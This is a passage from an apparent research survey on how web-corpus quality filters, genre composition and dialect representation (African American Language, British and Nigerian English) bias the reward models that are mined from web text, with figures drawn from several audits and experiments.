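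The other test used CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs in different countries, and a larger multilingual model. The model scored 61.6 per cent with the adapted filter and 61.4 with the multilingual filter. It scored 59.3 with a version of the adapted filter trained only on English pages. Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that the adaptation itself does not add regional or cultural bias.

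That conclusion is limited because both tests compare one quality filter with another, so they can't detect a bias that the filters share. The team acknowledges that it holds only if the original English classifier is unbiased. The model tested on CulturalBench had also trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before the experiment, which added just 63 billion. Results for single countries are noisy. The score on French customs fell from 64.3 to 57.1 per cent with the adapted filter, but that difference could be one question out of 14.

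A broader comparison in the same paper is more reassuring, as it found no visible loss of regional knowledge from classifier filtering. The larger model scored 38.0 per cent on regional knowledge when trained on a corpus that had rule-based cleaning but no quality classifier, compared with 38.2 and 38.6 per cent with the two adapted filters. But a model can learn a country's customs from encyclopaedic text written by outsiders, and none of these tests measured whose writing the filters removed.

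### Filtering with less exclusion

Without filtering, much of a model's training data would be spam and repeated privacy notices. Sabolčec and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on filtered text matched the baseline with as little as a tenth of the data. In their own experiments, keeping the best tenth of pages raised a small model's average benchmark score from 38.5 to 41.4 per cent. A larger model gained only 0.6 points, though it trained on filtered text only in a small final stage.

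Some of the benchmark gains from quality filtering could come from models having seen the questions in training. *Gaperon* describes a test in which researchers hid benchmark questions in a large web corpus and scored everything with several quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5 per cent. If copies of these questions had leaked onto the web, a filter that kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages would make them about ten times as common in the training data.

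Quality filters also do not reliably remove abuse. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one filter on Wikipedia and another on OpenWebText, and applied them to Common Crawl pages from 2024. The Wikipedia filter kept 85 per cent of all the sentences tested, but more than 90 per cent of those that a blocklist or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText filter kept 55 per cent of all sentences and 69 per cent of the flagged ones.

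The C4 blocklist, a tool aimed directly at abuse, also removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women in those pages and 2.3 per cent of the mentions of Western men. The quality filters, by contrast, removed more mentions of men. These figures concern the people named in a text, who are usually not its writers.

Much of the exclusion depends on how strict a filter is. Suppose two groups' quality scores follow bell curves of the same width, but group B's average is half a standard deviation below group A's. If a developer sets the cutoff so that 90 per cent of A's pages pass, 78 per cent of B's pass too. If only 10 per cent of A's pages pass, just 3.7 per cent of B's do. With the same classifier, the stricter cutoff makes a page from A 2.7 times as likely to pass as one from B.

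A developer who mainly wants to remove junk can therefore use a loose cutoff and exclude far fewer people. A cutoff that is too strict can also harm the model. Lucy and colleagues cite Leo Gao's finding that discarding too much text with one popular quality filter made models worse at later tasks.

Another option is to compare pages only with others of the same kind. Sabolčec and colleagues kept the best tenth of pages within each language, so languages with low overall scores stayed in the corpus. This could also work for genres or language varieties if developers could label them reliably. But the filter would still keep the pages in each group that came closest to its standard of good text. An AAL page written like an encyclopaedia entry would probably score higher than a typical AAL page.

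It is still unclear how much of the benchmark gain would remain with a gentler filter. Each of these studies measured either the gain or the exclusion of particular writers, but not both. A direct test would train models on data filtered at several cutoffs and report the benchmark results and the share of school newspapers or personal websites that passed at each cutoff.

### The filter behind a web-mined reward

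These questions apply to the reward model that Fan and colleagues trained on mathematical pages, because their main corpus, FineMath, is itself filtered. *IMU-1* used FineMath's quality scores to select pages for its model, with a cutoff of 3.7 at first and 4.1 later. A reward learned from FineMath therefore reflects an earlier decision about which explanations of mathematics are good.

The bell-curve example illustrates how such a decision could affect a reward. Suppose 1 per cent of mathematical pages are in language variety B and the rest are in variety A, and a filter keeps 3.7 per cent of the B pages but 10 per cent of the A pages. B's share of the kept pages falls to about 0.38 per cent, so a sample of 7,000 passages from them would include about 26 in B instead of 70.

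The effect on the score depends on the type of reward. For a prompt that reveals no variety, a log-likelihood reward would favour the A answer by 4.60 before filtering and by 5.58 afterwards. An ideal reward trained on continuation pairs from the filtered corpus would still favour neither answer, but it would have much less to learn from, with only about 3 comparisons between two B passages, down from 22.

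If a developer instead took the rejected passages from unfiltered pages, the A answer would score 0.98 higher than the B answer. The reward would learn to imitate the quality filter, including its lower scores for B. These figures are all inferred from the training objective and an invented gap between the two varieties. The audits of C4, school newspapers and personal websites tested other filters, so they don't measure the gap in FineMath.

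## Which genres dominate and what they teach

Quality filters change what kinds of text a corpus holds, as well as whose text it holds. A filter that keeps encyclopaedia entries and drops comment threads also removes a way of arguing, joking and admitting doubt. Researchers have to sort pages by genre before they can measure that effect.

### Sorting the web by genre

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 topics and 24 formats. A format is close to a genre, since it describes a page's style, purpose and origin. A recipe is a tutorial about food, while a restaurant review has the same topic but a different format. A large Meta model labelled sample pages, and the team trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifier chose the same format 91.8 per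 cent of the time.

Topic and format were almost independent, with a mutual information of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. When an algorithm grouped similar pages without labels, the groups matched topic (0.46) much more closely than format (0.13). A developer who uses automatic clusters to check a corpus's diversity could therefore miss the loss of a whole genre.

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses nine registers, the linguists' term for genres, and lets a page have more than one. A recipe that opens with a family story can count as both instructions and narrative, whereas Wettig and colleagues' classifier assigns each page only one genre. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable, but both show little speech or verse. In Wettig and colleagues' corpus, personal blogs supply 22.9 per cent of the tokens, transcripts of speech 2.5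 per cent, and creative writing, including poems and lyrics, 1.9 per cent. Myntti and colleagues' source had 695 billion tokens from wikis and information sites, 32 billion of speech and 20 billion of lyrics and poems.

### What selecting for benchmarks does

Wettig and colleagues then looked for the mix of formats that would most improve scores on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a passage. The team trained 512 very small models on different mixes, fitted a statistical model that predicts performance from the mix, and used it to search for the best mix. They capped each format at 6.5 times its original share. The table compares the result with the mixes that two common quality filters produce, with each format's share given as a percentage of tokens.

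| Format | Cleaned corpus | Chosen for both benchmarks | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 6.2 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Audio transcript | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
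| Creative writing | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| User review | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The benchmark mix raises the combined share of tutorials, academic writing and knowledge articles from 9.9 to 43.4 per cent of the corpus, while transcripts and reviews almost disappear. The two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, favour different genres. For MMLU alone, the search chose 16.8 per cent academic writing and 5.3 per cent tutorials. For HellaSwag alone, it chose 1.9 per cent academic writing and 20.2 per cent tutorials. Optimising for either benchmark alone would also have raised the share of personal blogs. Wettig and colleagues warn that these predictions are noisy because they rest on relatively few small models.

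A larger model trained on the benchmark mix of formats averaged 53.4 per cent on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6 for the original corpus. Also choosing topics the same way raised the average to 54.6, slightly above the FineWeb-Edu filter's 54.2.

Much of what that filter treats as quality is a matter of genre and subject. When the team picked pages at random but matched the filter's proportions of topics and formats, they kept 84 per cent of its average gain. With the DCLM filter, the same method kept only 35 per cent. DCLM also raises the share of comments, transcripts and creative writing, perhaps because its examples of good text include Reddit answers and chatbot replies. Filtering a corpus for quality therefore does not always remove conversational text, and the result depends on which filter the developer used.

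### Training on one genre at a time

Myntti and colleagues trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each register, for 100 billion tokens, and tested it on the same nine benchmarks.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages labelled both instructions and information | 46.5% |
| Random sample of all registers | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 44.7% |
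| Instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1% |
| Information sites and wikis | 43.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Speech (interviews, speeches) | 42.2% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Advertising and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

News did surprisingly badly, given that quality filters often use it as a model of good writing, and opinion did surprisingly well. Results also varied by task in ways the averages don't show. The model trained on instructions was among the best at reasoning about physical objects and among the worst on MMLU. The narrative model did well on social situations but barely beat guessing on hard science questions. None of the benchmarks tests poetic ability, as Myntti and colleagues point out, so the last row doesn't show that models learn nothing from verse.

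The team also combined registers. A mix of instructions, descriptions and pages that were both instructive and informational scored 46.6 per cent. Adding opinion raised the score to 47.5, then adding narrative lowered it to 47.2, and adding forum discussion lowered it to 46.4. Total training stayed at 100 billion tokens, so each addition left less room for the other genres, and discussion may have displaced more useful text. The team trained one model per mix, so some of these small gaps could be due to chance.

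Both projects trained language models, not reward models. Their results are relevant to rewards because developers often choose a backbone's training text by its effect on benchmarks like these. The backbone of a web-mined reward was therefore probably trained on text with a higher proportion of explanation, and a lower proportion of speech, than the web as a whole.

### What a genre carries besides its topic

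Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to cut the mould off a slice of bread and eat the rest. The three invented answers below give the same advice for the same reason.

| Genre | Answer | Features a reward could pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia entry | "Mould on soft bread usually extends below the visible patch. The whole loaf should be discarded." | No speaker, little doubt, formal vocabulary, no opponent |
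| Forum reply | "Nah, I'd bin it. Sorry Dave, cutting the green bit off doesn't help, it's already spread further than you can see." | First person, slang, open disagreement with a named person |
| Personal blog | "My gran always cut the green bit off, and so did I until a rough night last March. Turns out mould spreads well past the part you can see. I throw the loaf out now." | Story before the answer, the writer's own mistake as evidence, greater length |

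Each set of habits suits its setting but can cause trouble in a chatbot. A reward that favours the encyclopaedia's style may teach a model to state uncertain claims with confidence. Favouring the forum's style could make it blunt, and favouring the blog's could lead it to invent family stories.

How a reward ranks genres depends on how the developer built it. Forum answers make up 0.8 per cent of Wettig and colleagues' corpus, and personal blogs make up 22.9 per cent. Suppose that among passages following a bare question, the forum share rises to 20 per cent while the blog share stays the same, and that the two replies being scored are equally typical of their genres. An ideal reward trained on in-batch continuation pairs would then score the forum reply above the blog post by log(0.20/0.008), or 3.22. A log-likelihood reward would put the blog post ahead by 0.14, because blogs would still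 be slightly more common after the question. The wording of the prompt can therefore lead a reward to favour a particular genre and its habits.

Votes compare answers within one forum, so they can show which kind of reply voters prefer there, but not whether voters prefer forum replies to encyclopaedia entries. The results for Stack Exchange's mathematics board suggest that a standard based on such votes can carry over to other subjects.

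### What reward models have learned about style

The direct measurements on web-mined rewards concern length and formatting, only two of the features that distinguish genres. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested where a preference for length came from. They trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers labelled by upvotes, with the longer answer preferred in 59.6 per cent of pairs. When the model scored eight generated answers to the same question, the scores correlated with length at 0.55 on average.

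The team then discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, whatever the difference in length. In a reward model trained on the balanced pairs, the correlation between length and reward was −0.09, so most of the earlier preference for length had come from the imbalance in the votes. The model's accuracy at predicting votes fell from 70 to 61.9 per cent, as expected if voters tend to favour longer answers. Yet a language model trained with the balanced reward wrote answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated judges preferred them 57 per cent of the time.

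However, balancing isn't a general explanation. On a set of conversations with automatically generated labels, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models made their most confident predictions, including mistakes, on pairs where length pointed to the same answer. A few easy pairs may be enough to teach the shortcut.

Another of their experiments resembles training on continuation pairs. They added pairs in which the lower-voted answer to a question was preferred to a good answer to a different question. The correlation with length on Stack Exchange fell to 0.37, and accuracy rose to 72.6 per cent. This suggests that comparisons with off-topic text could make a web-mined reward less dependent on length. However, the added pairs did not shorten the answers produced after reinforcement learning, which still averaged 256 tokens.

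Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence in their WorldPM models, which they trained on votes. Stack Exchange votes correlated with length and, more weakly, with formatting such as lists and bold text. The models' choices correlated with both more strongly than the votes did, although less so as training went on. The team didn't alter the votes to test the cause.

Evidence from reward models trained on curated preferences covers more features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared the choices of four such models with those of human judges. They also tested three commercial chatbots as judges. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent. Their choices conflicted with the human majority in only about 15 per cent of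 cases for lists, but in more than half for jargon and vagueness.

The training pairs offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, it won 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4 per cent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Training pairs can therefore change these preferences, but the improvement was modest, so other sources, such as the backbone, may also contribute.

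A preference for length or detail isn't always a mistake. People often want thorough answers, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a narrower standard, under which extra words alone should never make a wrong answer beat a correct one.

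Whole genres have had less attention. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of creative or other subjective texts matched for objective quality. Models that output a single score chose the preferred text 52.7 per cent of the time, close to chance. Accuracy varied widely by genre, with individual models scoring from 18.2 to 92 per cent. A score of 18.2 per cent means the model usually chose the text that readers of that genre liked less. This suggests it was applying another genre's standards, though the scores alone can't show where it learned them.

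Training on votes from the genre itself appears to help. Fein and colleagues trained reward models on Reddit stories, and these models predicted readers' votes better than the best general-purpose chatbot they tried, which was right 73 per cent of the time.

### Genre, dialect and social group

Selecting text by genre can also change a corpus's mix of dialects. Suppose language variety B makes up 5 per cent of comment sections, 2 per cent of personal blogs and 0.1 per cent of everything else. With the format shares that Wettig and colleagues measured, B would make up 0.94 per cent of the original corpus. The FineWeb-Edu filter's mix of formats would reduce that to 0.62 per cent, and DCLM's would raise it to 1.20 per cent, even if neither filter responded to dialect. If a filter also gave B lower scores within each genre, B's share would be lower than these figures.

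Other differences between varieties of English appear across genres. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared matched American and British spellings. The American forms had a share of 87 per cent in a corpus of books, 73 per cent in Wikipedia and 75 per cent in C4's web pages. Adding more encyclopaedia entries or web pages would therefore not remove the American majority.

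Social group is separate from both dialect and genre, because people change how they write to suit the occasion. A Black historian who writes articles in Mainstream US English would benefit from a reward's preference for academic prose, while a white teenager who mostly posts in comment threads would not. The same preference could still harm Black writers on average if more of their online writing is conversational. An audit that compares AAL tweets with newspaper articles can't show whether a reward is responding to dialect or genre. To separate the two, auditors would need the same content as both a tweet and an article, each in AAL and in Mainstream US English. To learn how the reward affects social groups, they would also need to know who writes each kind of text.

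## How dialects and national varieties fare

Web corpora contain very little African American Language (AAL), and much of the text that looks like AAL probably isn't. A mined reward can learn how people write in a language variety only from the examples it gets, so both their number and their authenticity matter.

### How much AAL the corpora hold

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open corpora for AAL. They used the same classifier as the audit of C4's blocklist and counted every document for which the classifier rated AAL the most likely label. The table gives some of their results, and its last column shows the expected number of AAL documents in 7,000, roughly the number of passages in the datasets that Fan and colleagues published.

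| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL | Expected in 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (little filtering) | 0.18% | 13 |
| Dolma | 0.12% | 8 |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% | 8 |
| C4 | 0.07% | 5 |
| FineWeb | 0.03% | 2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% | 0.7 |
| RedPajama | 0.007% | 0.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | 0.06 |

The two-variety example for continuation pairs assumed that the rarer variety made up 1 per cent of the corpus, or 70 of 7,000 passages. The actual share of African American Language (AAL) is smaller.

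African American Language's share of FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of its share of FineWeb, the corpus FineWeb-Edu's pages come from. The C4 blocklist caused a much smaller drop. The figure for RedPajama-v2 comes from a sample and could be off by half in either direction.

All these counts depend on the classifier. To check it, Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAL with a background in linguistics to read 1,054 texts that it had flagged in C4. The annotators looked for recognisable features of AAL, such as the "be" in "He be driving". They tended to find such features less often in texts where the classifier's confidence was higher.

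| Classifier's probability of AAL | Pages in C4 | Texts where annotators found AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

Weighted by the number of pages in each row, these figures imply that about 42 per cent of the pages contain AAL. Many of the others are lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The classifier learned which words are common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods, and a page of rappers' names may consist almost entirely of such words. Ordinary prose in AAL shares most of its vocabulary with other kinds of English, which probably lowers its score.

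The classifier also seems to miss real AAL. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) ran it on 2,365 AAL texts by human writers and speakers, mostly tweets, and it gave AAL an average probability of only 0.39. The shares in the first table therefore include many false positives and omit an unknown number of real AAL pages. They are more useful for comparing corpora than for estimating how much AAL each contains. Even the comparison can mislead, because a strict filter removes lists of rappers' names as well as AAL.

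### Imitations of AAL

The annotators also judged that 51 per cent of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Of these, 70 per cent didn't seem to have been written by a person. C4 predates chatbots, so these texts may have been spam or badly scraped pages. The rest included forum posts that exaggerated AAL and marketing copy that borrowed it, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below."

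Such judgements can be wrong. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, annotators rated 21 per cent of real AAL texts as unnatural or probably not human. The figure for C4 is higher, at about 36 per cent of texts with AAL features, so error alone is unlikely to explain it.

About 12 per cent of the pages labelled African American Language (AAL) in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but few people write to a chatbot in the style of lyrics. Annotators rated 24.5 per cent of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, although they agreed on this no more often than expected by chance.

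These imitations could affect a reward trained on continuation pairs, which ideally favours answers in the prompt's own variety. If much of the corpus's apparent AAL is lyrics, spam and advertising, the reward would often favour those kinds of text after an AAL prompt. This is an inference from the training objective, and nobody has tested it on a trained reward model.

### Whether filters prefer mainstream English

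Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on texts from RedPajama-v2. A classifier had rated half of the texts at least 80 per cent likely to be African American Language (AAL), and the other half were equally clear cases of white-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters gave the white-aligned texts higher average scores and so were more likely to keep them.

The result fits the earlier audits, but the way the texts were selected weakens it. In C4, the annotators found AAL features in fewer than a third of texts above the same 80 per cent threshold. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the "AAL" texts were keyword lists that a filter ought to remove. Two of the three filters that didn't favour white-aligned English used Wikipedia as a model of good text. Wikipedia has many articles about musicians, which might explain why those filters kept pages full of artists' names.

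A second experiment compared transcripts of interviews with AAL speakers, hip hop lyrics, and tweets that the classifier had labelled AAL. The classifier's confusion between AAL and artists' names could affect only the tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. Genre therefore affects which AAL survives filtering. Interview transcripts are rare online, however, so crawlers seldom find the form of AAL that most filters score highest.

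### American English as the default

British English allows a simpler test because its speakers face much less prejudice than speakers of AAL. If models still favour American forms, the likelier cause is how often those forms appear in the training data. Nayeem and Rafiei traced 1,813 pairs, such as "color" and "colour" or "elevator" and "lift", from training corpora to finished models. Many of the British forms are also standard in India, Nigeria and Australia.

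American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora examined and in all 21 datasets used for later training. In those 21 datasets, 76 per cent of the matched words were American. The share was 81 per cent in the data for preferences, reward modelling and safety.

Stanford Human Preferences, one of the preference datasets, takes its answers from Reddit and its labels from Reddit votes. Its American share, 72.4 per cent, was the lowest of the preference and safety datasets, and the highest, 86.9 per cent, was in PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. On this evidence, mining preferences from Reddit wouldn't make the American tilt worse than in the usual datasets. But the researchers counted words in all the answers together, so the figures don't show whether voters preferred one spelling. Anyone with the dataset could check this by counting how often the answer with "colour"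 lost.

Tokenisers also tend to use fewer tokens for American forms than for British ones. In nine tokenisers, British vocabulary needed 13 to 19 per cent more tokens than the American equivalents. British spellings needed 3 to 5 per cent more in all but one, where the difference was negligible. Developers reuse one another's tokenisers. The one in StableLM-2, from a British company, splits every word in the test exactly as GPT-4's does.

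The most relevant result for web-mined rewards is that the British version of every spelling pair compared was harder for all ten models to predict. The researchers put each pair into short sentences such as "The word is colour" and kept only pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens. The average gap was 0.19 to 0.30 per token in the five models without later training, and it was larger in all five versions with later training, at 0.23 to 0.42.

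A pretrained model's prediction loss is its log-likelihood reward with the sign reversed, so this experiment comes close to measuring a web-mined reward directly, although it wasn't designed to. With a gap of 0.2 per token, a six-token sentence scores 1.2 lower in its British version. If the reward adds up log-probabilities, that difference remains however long the rest of the answer is, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the American version a 77 per cent chance of being preferred. If the reward averages them over a 200-token answer, the difference shrinks to 0.006, and the two versions are almost tied. Averaging therefore largely removes the penalty for one British spelling, though an answer full of them would still score lower.

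Models also tend to write in American English. Nayeem and Rafiei put everyday and factual questions to ten models from 2024 and 2025. When the prompt asked simply for English, software classified 66 to 79 per cent of each model's answers as American. When it asked for British English, the software still classified 30 to 70 per cent as American. The American share of GPT-4o's answers to factual questions fell from 79 to 45 per cent, while StableLM-2's barely changed. The software was right about 93 per cent of the time on news articles, so some of the answers it still classified as American may be misclassifications.

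Other national varieties can fare worse because models have less text to learn them from. Ugwuanyi describes an experiment in which the linguist Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result exaggerated the variety's features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, which Nigerian academics wouldn't use in an abstract.

Readers' attitudes could also affect rewards based on votes. In 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school, and that foreign teachers already suspected them of cheating. Voters who share Graham's suspicion might mark down an answer in formal Nigerian English, and a reward trained on their votes would also penalize that style. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

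### Reward models on AAL

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from the RewardBench benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and both answers into African American Language (AAL), using one program that changes grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and another that respells words to suggest their pronunciation. They then checked whether each model still preferred the better answer.

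The 17 models chose correctly between 70 and 89 per cent of the time in Mainstream US English. Accuracy fell for all of them in the African American Language (AAL) version, by an average of 4 percentage points and by as much as 7. The fall was statistically significant for 12 models.

In one case, translation into AAL changed the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One model preferred a polite refusal before the translation and the answer "1234" after it. The model may have misinterpreted the AAL question. But the translation also changed the refusal, which now mentioned "deh owner of deh device", and left "1234" unchanged, so the model may simply have given the refusal a lower score for its odd spelling.

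The programs often produced odd spellings, such as "ufenize" for "euthanize" and "uploat" for "upload", which look more like typing errors than AAL. In earlier work, AAL speakers rated the respelling program 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

Translation quality matters even more in a second test, where the researchers compared scores for the same text in the two varieties. They used the machine translations and 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly AAL tweets that people had rewritten in Mainstream US English.

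| Reward models that | Machine-translated text | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured Mainstream US English | 17 | 6 |
| Favoured AAL | 0 | 9 |
| Had no significant preference | 0 | 2 |

The preferences were also stronger on machine-translated text, where the gap in average scores ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On human-written text, no model favoured Mainstream US English by more than 0.34 standard deviations.

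A developer who saw only the first column might add a correction in favour of AAL to every model. If the models mainly penalise garbled spelling, that correction would strengthen a preference for AAL that nine of them already have. But the human-written texts had no prompts, and a reward model's score for a tweet that answers nothing may be a poor guide to how it scores answers. Mire and colleagues recommend collecting pairs of real answers by AAL speakers, which would resolve the question.

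How a model computes its score may also matter. Five of the 17 are chat models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes a language model on preference pairs without adding a scoring head. They score an answer by the log of the ratio between its probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference model. On the human-written texts, four of the five DPO models favoured AAL, including the three models that favoured it most. Of the 12 models with scoring heads, five favoured AAL, five favoured Mainstream US English, and two showed no clear preference. On the machine translations, the DPO models also had weaker preferences for Mainstream US English, averaging 0.52 standard deviations compared with 0.75 for the models with scoring heads.

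This pattern is consistent with the analysis of continuation pairs, where a similar division removes the common variety's advantage. But the evidence is weak, because the models differ in training data and backbone, and the fifth chat model had the strongest preference for Mainstream US English of all 17 models on the human-written texts.

A third test measured whether the models reward answering people in their own variety. All 17 scored the mainstream version of an answer above the AAL version, whether the prompt was mainstream or machine-translated AAL. An ideal continuation reward would favour the AAL answer after the AAL prompt. Because this test also used the machine translations, a penalty for strange spellings could explain much of the result.

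### How far the findings carry over

The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested were trained on curated preference datasets rather than mined from web text, at least where the training data is public. Some of these datasets are mixtures whose contents the researchers don't break down, so they may include some forum votes. Four of the models have no public list of training data. The results therefore can't show how a reward trained on continuations or votes alone would treat AAL.

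The backbones are a more plausible link. Most of the 17 models use Llama, Mistral, Qwen or Gemma, and Fan and colleagues built their web-trained rewards on Llama and Qwen. A web-mined reward could inherit a preference for mainstream text if that preference comes from the backbone, but might avoid it if it comes from annotators or from the chatbots that wrote the compared answers. Mire and colleagues found that African American Language (AAL) was scarce in the preference datasets and suggested that this scarcity is partly the cause, but they didn't retrain any model to check.

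### Tracing the gap through a model

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, looked for the source of the gap by comparing matched texts at several stages of a language model's development. The main test set had 1,200 problems in algorithms, logic, mathematics and planning, each written in both Mainstream US English and AAL. Yang tested eight recent language models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and in all 16 cases they were 1.5 to 5.7 points less accurate on the AAL versions. GPT-5.5 with reasoning, for example, scored 91.1 per cent in Mainstream US English and 88.0 per cent in AAL.

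Spelling noise doesn't seem to explain this gap. Random character changes and translation into other languages lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points on average, compared with 3.1 for AAL. The reward model study lacked this kind of control, although the control here tested solving problems rather than scoring answers.

The tokeniser also wasn't the main cause of the accuracy gap between the two varieties. AAL needed slightly more tokens per word, so Yang tested nine models on text split into single characters. The gap narrowed in four models and widened in five.

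Yang also compared gradients, which show how training on a given text would change a model. The gradients for the AAL and Mainstream US English versions of a problem had an average similarity of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for two unrelated problems in Mainstream US English. Deleting 15 per cent of a problem's characters had about the same effect as rewriting it in AAL. Unrelated problems from one benchmark may share stock phrases and formats, which would raise their similarity, so comparing against them may exaggerate how disruptive AAL is.

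The same nine base models assigned AAL text a lower log-probability than the mainstream version, by an average of 0.56 per token. As with British spelling, this measurement applies almost directly to likelihood rewards. Unlike with British spelling, averaging over tokens doesn't shrink the gap, because features of AAL occur throughout the text. With average log-probability as the reward and a β of 0.1, a gap of 0.56 would multiply the odds of the mainstream version by about 270. The texts were problems, not answers, so the gap for typical chatbot replies could be larger or smaller.

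### What the Dialect Tax found in reward models

Yang tested ten reward models from the developers Skywork, QRM and Ai2. These are also conventional reward models, trained on labelled preference pairs rather than mined from the web. Yang gave each model a problem in each of the two varieties, followed by the same correct answer, and compared the scores.

The differences were small, and their direction varied. Five models scored the answer significantly higher after the mainstream problem, three after the AAL problem, and two showed no significant difference. Averaged over all ten models, scores were higher for Mainstream US English on algorithm problems, higher for AAL on logic and planning, and about equal on mathematics. Ai2's reward model built on base Llama 8B favoured the mainstream problems by 0.41, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured the AAL problems by 0.19.

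These differences matter less in practice than they seem to. If an AAL prompt lowers the score of every answer by the same amount, their ranking stays the same. The differences would be a practical problem only if the dialect of the question changed which answer scored highest, and Yang could not test this because the experiment scored just one answer to each question.

Yang also scored single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, which Christian and colleagues had used to study backbones. In all ten reward models, tokens that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher overall than those that appeared only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is weak evidence that the models reward dialect, because "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any variety. The result shows that a reward model's scores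 for isolated words can't predict how it will score whole texts in a dialect.

Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage, but the study supports only the claim that gaps are visible at every stage. Yang trained no models, so the experiments can't show which stage creates a gap and which only passes it on.

### Being understood and being imitated

A chatbot can understand a question in African American Language (AAL) without answering in AAL. This matters when deciding what a fair reward should do, because speakers may want a chatbot to understand AAL but not to reply in it.

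In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) took 100 scripted dialogues with characters such as doctors and teachers and had three language models rewrite the chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy AAL. Twelve university students who regularly use AAL rated the written versions. The original mainstream style scored highest on every quality they rated, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and for suiting the chatbot's role. Ratings generally fell as the AAL got heavier.

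The results were different for speech. Eight students heard versions in a synthetic voice based on a recording of an African American speaker. They rated this voice highest when it used mainstream wording, above a standard American voice with the same words. With a little AAL in the wording, it still scored higher than the standard voice on warmth, similarity to the listener and willingness to engage, but with heavy AAL it scored worse on most measures.

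The students were judging a machine's version of AAL. The chatbot was meant to sound like a middle-aged African American woman, but some raters thought it sounded like a young man. The heavy version differed from the others mainly in having many more phonetic spellings, which Finch and colleagues suspect came across as exaggerated and offensive. The sample was also small, and the students read or heard finished conversations instead of taking part in them. The study is therefore better evidence against current imitations of AAL than against chatbots using AAL in general.

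If those preferences are typical, a reward model can favour mainstream answers to AAL questions without failing its users. It fails them if it becomes worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones because the question is in AAL, or if it gives lower scores to AAL that someone has asked for, such as dialogue for a play.

The tests so far don't separate how well models interpret a question in AAL from how they score answers written in it. Mire and colleagues translated both the question and the answers when they measured accuracy, so a lower score could reflect either. A cleaner test would put only the question in AAL and leave both answers in Mainstream US English. The team scored such combinations when testing whether models favor answers in the same variety as the question, but reported only which variety scored higher, not how often the better answer did.

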